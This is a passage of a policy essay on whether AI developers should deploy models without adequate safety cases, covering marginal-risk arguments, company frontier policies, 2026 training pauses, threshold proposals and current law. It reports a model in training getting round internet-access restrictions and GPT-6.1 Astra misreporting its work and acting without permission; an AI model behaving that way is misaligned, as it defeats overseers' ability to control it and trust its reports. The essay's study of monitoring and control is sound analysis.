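If the model would save 100,000 lives a year, a six-week delay would mean about 11,500 more deaths. To prevent more deaths than that, the delay would have to lower the chance of a disaster that kills a million people by more than about 1 in 87. If the disaster would kill a billion, the threshold falls to about 1 in 87,000. So when the possible harm is very large, a short delay can be worthwhile even if it improves safety only slightly.

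But if nobody knows how to build a defence, six more weeks may not improve safety. The developer then has to show that the risk is small enough for the benefits to outweigh it, but its evidence about the size of the risk is the safety case that fell short. For much the same reason, ONR does not let operators use ALARP to complete an inadequate case.

A limited release can also provide much of the benefit of a wide one. Scientific American reports that Anthropic at first withheld Mythos from the public because it was too good at finding software vulnerabilities. The public still got some of the protection through the work of Anthropic's partners on cyberdefence. A developer justifying a wider release should therefore count only the benefits that a limited release wouldn't provide. However, limiting a release does more to prevent misuse than to contain misalignment, because a misaligned model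 could also do harm inside the company.

### Would rivals deploy anyway?

Marginal risk is the risk that a deployment adds to what already exists. Suppose four companies already sell models that would help a terrorist make a weapon. If a fifth company withholds an equally helpful model, it protects almost nobody, because the terrorist can use one of the other four, and its honest customers lose a useful product. Low marginal risk then seems to justify deployment, provided the fifth model really is no more helpful to the terrorist than the others.

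The argument works because the terrorist can substitute one model for another. Misaligned models are not substitutes in this way, since each is a separate source of danger. If $n$ developers each deploy a model that has an independent chance $p$ of causing a disaster, the last deployment adds

$$\left[1-(1-p)^n\right] - \left[1-(1-p)^{n-1}\right] = p\,(1-p)^{n-1}.$$

If five developers each have an independent 1% chance of causing a failure, the fifth raises the chance of at least one failure by 0.96 percentage points, barely less than the 1 point it would add alone, so the existence of four other dangerous models is almost no excuse for deploying another.

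A developer could reply that the chances are not independent. If all five companies train their models in similar ways, the same flaw may make every model misaligned, and a rival's model would then cause the disaster even if the fifth company held back. This reply is reasonable, and it is one of the few cases where a common cause supports deployment. But the developer would have to show that its rivals' models share the flaw and would do similar damage, which is difficult when it cannot tell whether its own model has the flaw.

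Even for misuse, every developer can make the marginal argument at the same time. Each of the five companies can truthfully say that withholding its own model would achieve nothing while the other four are available. But if all five withheld their models, the terrorist would get no help from any of them, so their decisions to deploy together create the whole risk.

The baseline also rises with each riskier release. Suppose no developer releases a model more than 10% riskier than the riskiest one already on the market. After 25 releases that each use the full allowance, the newest model is almost 11 times as risky as the original baseline ($1.1^{25} \approx 10.8$), even though every developer followed the rule. NASA's managers made a similar mistake when they treated earlier O-ring damage as a reason to accept more of it. A developer can avoid this by also measuring each model against a fixed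 limit.

The prediction that rivals will deploy anyway needs evidence. Developers often do not know what their competitors are planning, and Altman and Brockman complain that OpenAI makes important safety decisions without knowing whether other companies follow comparable standards. That uncertainty makes caution riskier for a developer, but it also means the developer cannot assume its rivals will be reckless.

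### How company policies treat competition

OpenAI's policy allows a version of the marginal argument under stated conditions. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds for dangerous capabilities. A model that reaches "High" must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before OpenAI deploys it. A model that reaches "Critical" must also have them during development. But if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its requirements. It says it would first:

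- rigorously confirm that the risk landscape has changed;
- publicly acknowledge the adjustment;
- assess that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
- keep its safeguards "at a level more protective".

The public acknowledgement is useful, because outsiders can object only if they know that OpenAI has lowered its requirements. The condition about overall risk is harder to enforce, because it is the marginal argument itself and OpenAI judges whether it holds. "More protective" does not set a fixed minimum. If it means more protective than the rival's safeguards, fairly weak safeguards would qualify whenever the rival had none. In August 2026, OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework, much of which dated from 2023, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework*.

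Anthropic went further in February 2026, when it adopted version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its policy for managing catastrophic risks. Earlier versions committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. In the new version, Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, this "could result in a world that is less safe". Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic now promises to hold back only if it is in the lead. If competitors have strong safety measures, it plans at least to match them, but it will not keep delaying if a considerable effort to do so fails.

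Amodei says that American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If that is true and Anthropic would need a bigger lead before it felt able to pause, a commitment to pause that depends on having a lead would have little practical effect.

The policy has some strengths. Anthropic has to publish regular risk reports, which are supposed to describe the absolute risk from its models even where the marginal risk is small. Readers can then see the total risk, which a marginal argument would leave out. Anthropic also separates what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should have to do. Mowshowitz objects that the policy sets no requirement a model must meet before release, and that Anthropic decides whether its own argument for safety is strong enough. He regards the policy as a plan that Anthropic can change at any time. This fairly describes its legal force,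 though Anthropic may still follow the plan.

The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework says its recommended precautions are effective only if all relevant developers provide similar protection, and that the company's adoption of them may depend on whether others adopt them too. This is sensible for some precautions, such as security, because protecting one company's model achieves little if criminals have already stolen equally capable models from every other company. But other companies' lack of precautions is a poor reason to deploy a possibly misaligned model, for the reasons above.

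### Does a careful developer at the frontier make things safer?

Anthropic's main justification for building powerful AI at all is that doing so lets it influence how others build it. Amodei calls this a "race to the top". Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* quotes him explaining that this means showing that responsible practices are possible and using "market-like forces" to spread them, not rushing to build safe AI before somebody else builds unsafe AI. For example, when a recruit joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says those companies become much more interested in the practice after a few recruits have done so.

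There is some evidence for this kind of influence. After Anthropic promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company, OpenAI made the same promise. The influence can also run the other way. When OpenAI published a technical measure of its models' progress in November 2026, Microsoft soon published a comparable figure.

Whether a careful developer lowers the total risk depends on what happens to its rivals. Suppose a careless company's model has a 2% chance of causing a disaster and a careful company's model has a 1% chance:

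| Effect of the careful company's deployment | Total chance of disaster |
|---|---|
| It never deploys | 2% |
| It replaces the careless company's model | 1% |
| It deploys alongside the careless company | about 3% |
| It deploys, and its example halves the careless company's risk | about 2% |

So the careful company must do a lot of good just to offset the danger of its own model, and more if its presence also makes the careless company hurry. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic is encouraging others to race towards superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) as well as towards better practices. He adds that a company could set an example from second place. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei accepts that point. But a company in second place may have less influence and less experience with the most dangerous models.

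A bigger problem is that the argument supports being at the frontier more than it supports any particular deployment. A careful developer influences others partly by refusing to do what they would do. If it deploys a model without an adequate safety case, it shows them that they can do without one too. The developer could reply that it needs the revenue to stay at the frontier. That may be true of its products overall, but it could give the same reply for every model.

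A reader also has to decide which developer is the careful one. Amodei says Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its lead for the sake of its mission. Scientific American reports that sceptics suspect dramatic warnings are partly business strategy, since they could draw regulators' attention to the frontier while Anthropic keeps racing towards it. Before its stock-market flotation, Anthropic told investors that its call to pace the frontier "does not describe our own model development or release timelines", according to Mowshowitz in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. The statement does not prove bad faith, but it is a reason not to treat the call as a binding promise.

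Amodei has also said that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Mowshowitz sees no explanation of how the company would find this out. That is a serious gap if the danger is hidden misalignment.

### When developers held back

Competition does not always force developers to carry on. In 2026, OpenAI stopped some of its work twice and cancelled a release, and Anthropic postponed training its next model.

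In August, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it planned to deploy, and kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer. The pauses followed the attack on Hugging Face and early evidence that OpenAI's Astra model might reach the Critical threshold for cyberattacks, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). OpenAI used the time to isolate its research systems better and extend its monitoring, which it estimated would add about 20% to the computing cost of running the monitored models. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra had reached the threshold and needed stronger safeguards.

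Later that month, a model in training got around restrictions on its internet access. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. OpenAI has also built a system that can halt its research models' output within 35 seconds of an order. This makes pausing easier, provided somebody notices the problem and gives the order.

Of these cases, the withheld release of GPT-6.1 Astra most directly concerns whether to deploy. Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes a Wall Street Journal article reporting that the model was less honest with users than its predecessor about what it had and had not done. It was also more likely to push ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when this might be unsafe. OpenAI cancelled the release but hoped to train later models from the same base.

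Altman described the decision to stop the release as part of the normal course of business, because the model would not have been good for users. Since a deceptive assistant is also a bad product, the decision is weaker evidence that OpenAI will sacrifice its commercial interests for safety. It is still good evidence that alignment tests can stop a release when a model misbehaves visibly.

On 30 November Anthropic announced that it would delay pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said no specific incident had prompted the delay. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, he called six weeks "substantial" because American companies are close together and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. A six-week delay would use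 up an eighth to a quarter of such a lead. Anthropic will extend the delay if its safety work has not progressed enough by January.

The delay was also partial. *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (UA.News, 2026) explains that smaller-scale research continued and would make up some of the lost time. Anthropic had released two new frontier models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, earlier in November, according to the Bulgarian article *Страх от загуба на контрол*. Anthropic and OpenAI both say they want to slow this work rather than stop it.

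| Developer | What it held back | For how long | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Reinforcement learning on models for deployment | Two weeks | Weak isolation and monitoring |
| OpenAI, September | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | 11 days | A model got round internet restrictions |
| OpenAI, September | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Cancelled | Deception and exceeding its authority |
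| Anthropic, November | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks | Security and alignment below its new standard |

These decisions weaken the claim that a developer has no choice. But they were all fairly short or limited to one model, so they do not show that a company would stop for years if it could find no defence against misalignment. Altman and Brockman say OpenAI's September pause came "at a real competitive cost". Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that month that OpenAI would "unilaterally withhold further scaling as needed", but he did not think one company's restraint would be enough.

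OpenAI has since said, in *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026), that during research it "cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm". It therefore trains frontier models without live internet access and uses teams of its strongest models to look for ways out. It has also introduced safety cases and requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and again before release.

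OpenAI says that alignment and system-level controls become more important as models gain access to more systems. This access is hard to avoid, because an assistant that cannot reach the internet or a user's files is much less useful. But it means that the strictest isolation ends when more people start to be exposed to the model. By then, the evidence of alignment has to be considerably stronger than it was during training.

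### Proposals for shared thresholds

If every developer is waiting for the others to slow down, an agreement or a law could let them all slow down together. OpenAI and Amodei each proposed one in November 2026.

Pachocki set out OpenAI's version on 22 November. He wants developers to agree on capability limits that they will not cross until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. To measure capability he proposes perplexity, which indicates how well a model predicts text. If a model assigns probability $P(w_i)$ to each of the $N$ tokens (words or parts of words) that actually come next, then, using natural logarithms,

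$$\text{log-perplexity} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln P(w_i).$$

On OpenAI's main test set, where a lower score means better predictions, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. A model at about 0.76 began to produce important new mathematics. Pachocki expects further abilities between 0.70 and 0.68, but does not know what they will be and says OpenAI may not be testing for them. He did not say where the first limit should be, according to Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI’s chief scientist Jakub Pachocki*.

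Perplexity measures pretraining, so a limit based on it would miss much of what developers add afterwards. Mowshowitz points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores, although OpenAI released them almost three years apart and GPT-5.2 is far more capable. A limit just below GPT-4's score would have allowed all of that progress. Companies also divide text into tokens differently, which makes their models' scores hard to compare. Pachocki acknowledges both problems and would use other measurements as well.

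Altman and Brockman's essay generalises this, arguing that developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each successive threshold. At the first threshold, Altman and Brockman would focus on monitorability, meaning how reliably people or other systems can detect a model's mistakes and unsafe behaviour from its reasoning and actions. Pachocki's example of a suitable milestone is a successor to today's methods of monitoring a model's written reasoning.

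Altman and Brockman's proposal would not let a developer proceed on an alignment argument alone, at least at the first threshold. The developer would have to show that it can monitor the model, which means building a safeguard. They also say that even a perfectly aligned AI might be beyond human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding, so they want limits on how far AI gets ahead of people.

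Amodei's proposal, published a few hours earlier on the same day, relies on law. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) lists five principles for companies at or near the frontier:

1. They must assess risks when they start training a new frontier model and when they start using it internally, as well as before release. They must also disclose serious incidents.
2. A government agency or licensed outsiders must test and audit the models, and the authorities must be able to block training, internal use or release if the risk to society is unacceptable.
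3. Independent evaluators must have access close to that of employees, so that they can check how safety measures work in practice.
4. Companies must wait about 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve its successor. The authorities could extend the wait.
5. Models that reach certain capability levels must meet matching standards of safety and security, or the authorities can stop their training or deployment.

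The waiting period is meant to stop AI from improving itself in a loop before people have time to examine each new model. Anthropic is already trying a shorter version, which keeps a new frontier model out of capability research for 14 days.

The proposals differ mostly in who decides:

| | OpenAI's proposal | Amodei's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Form | Standards agreed between developers | Federal law |
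| What a developer must show | Sufficient safeguards at each threshold, starting with monitorability | Risk assessments, acceptable results in outside tests, and safety that matches capability |
| Who could stop a developer | Not specified | Government authorities |

Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* criticises OpenAI for not saying who would verify compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the agreement. An agreement without these provisions would do little to weaken the marginal argument, since each developer could still suspect the others of cheating. Amodei's version deals with this better, but officials would have to decide what risk is unacceptable, and he does not say what evidence of alignment should satisfy them. Mowshowitz also worries that companies could write risk assessments that satisfy the law without being candid,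 and he thinks evaluators have not yet received the full access the companies promised.

Neither proposal specifies what should happen if a developer has strong evidence of alignment but no defence in case the evidence is wrong. OpenAI's emphasis on monitoring suggests that the developer should wait. Under Amodei's plan, the answer would depend on the standards the authorities set.

### What the law requires now

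European law comes closest to barring a developer from deploying. The European Union's AI Act requires companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, which include loss of control. Companies can use a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply. A company that signs the code's safety chapter has to set in advance the level of each risk it will accept, leave a safety margin, and go ahead only if it finds the risks acceptable. Otherwise it has to take further measures, which may include restricting or withdrawing the model. The European Commission can also order a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

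Under the code, a company proposes its own criteria for acceptable risk, so it could still conclude that the risk from misalignment is acceptable because misalignment is very unlikely. It has to justify that conclusion to the Commission, but unlike a nuclear operator, which needs its regulator's approval, it can release the model without the Commission's approval. The code would prevent a company from deploying a model whose risk it had found unacceptable, whatever the benefits.

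American state laws mainly require openness. Under California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, large frontier developers must publish a safety framework, follow it, and report serious incidents, but each company largely decides how strict its framework is. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic wrote a compliance document for this law separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy. A company can therefore make its legal obligations narrower than its public aims.

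New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in 2025, would have forbidden a large developer to deploy a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Amendments agreed with the governor removed that rule and brought the law closer to California's SB 53. The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as transparency bills. Anthropic supported all three, but by June 2026 Amodei thought transparency was no longer enough and wanted an agency that could block dangerous models.

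None of these measures forbids deployment just because nobody knows how to limit the harm if a model is misaligned. The White House Accord that six technology companies signed in September cannot forbid it either because, as Mint notes, the accord is not legally enforceable. The American government can restrict a model in other ways. In June 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest frontier models, citing undefined national security concerns, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*. Such an order can limit who uses a model, but it does not require the developer to show that the model is safe.

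Ordinary liability law also gives developers a reason to be careful, because victims can sue a company that failed to take reasonable care. Amodei wants to keep that liability even for companies that comply with AI regulations. Liability works best for harms a company can afford to pay for. Once the damage exceeds everything the company owns, a worse disaster costs its shareholders nothing more, so liability gives them too little reason to prevent the largest disasters.
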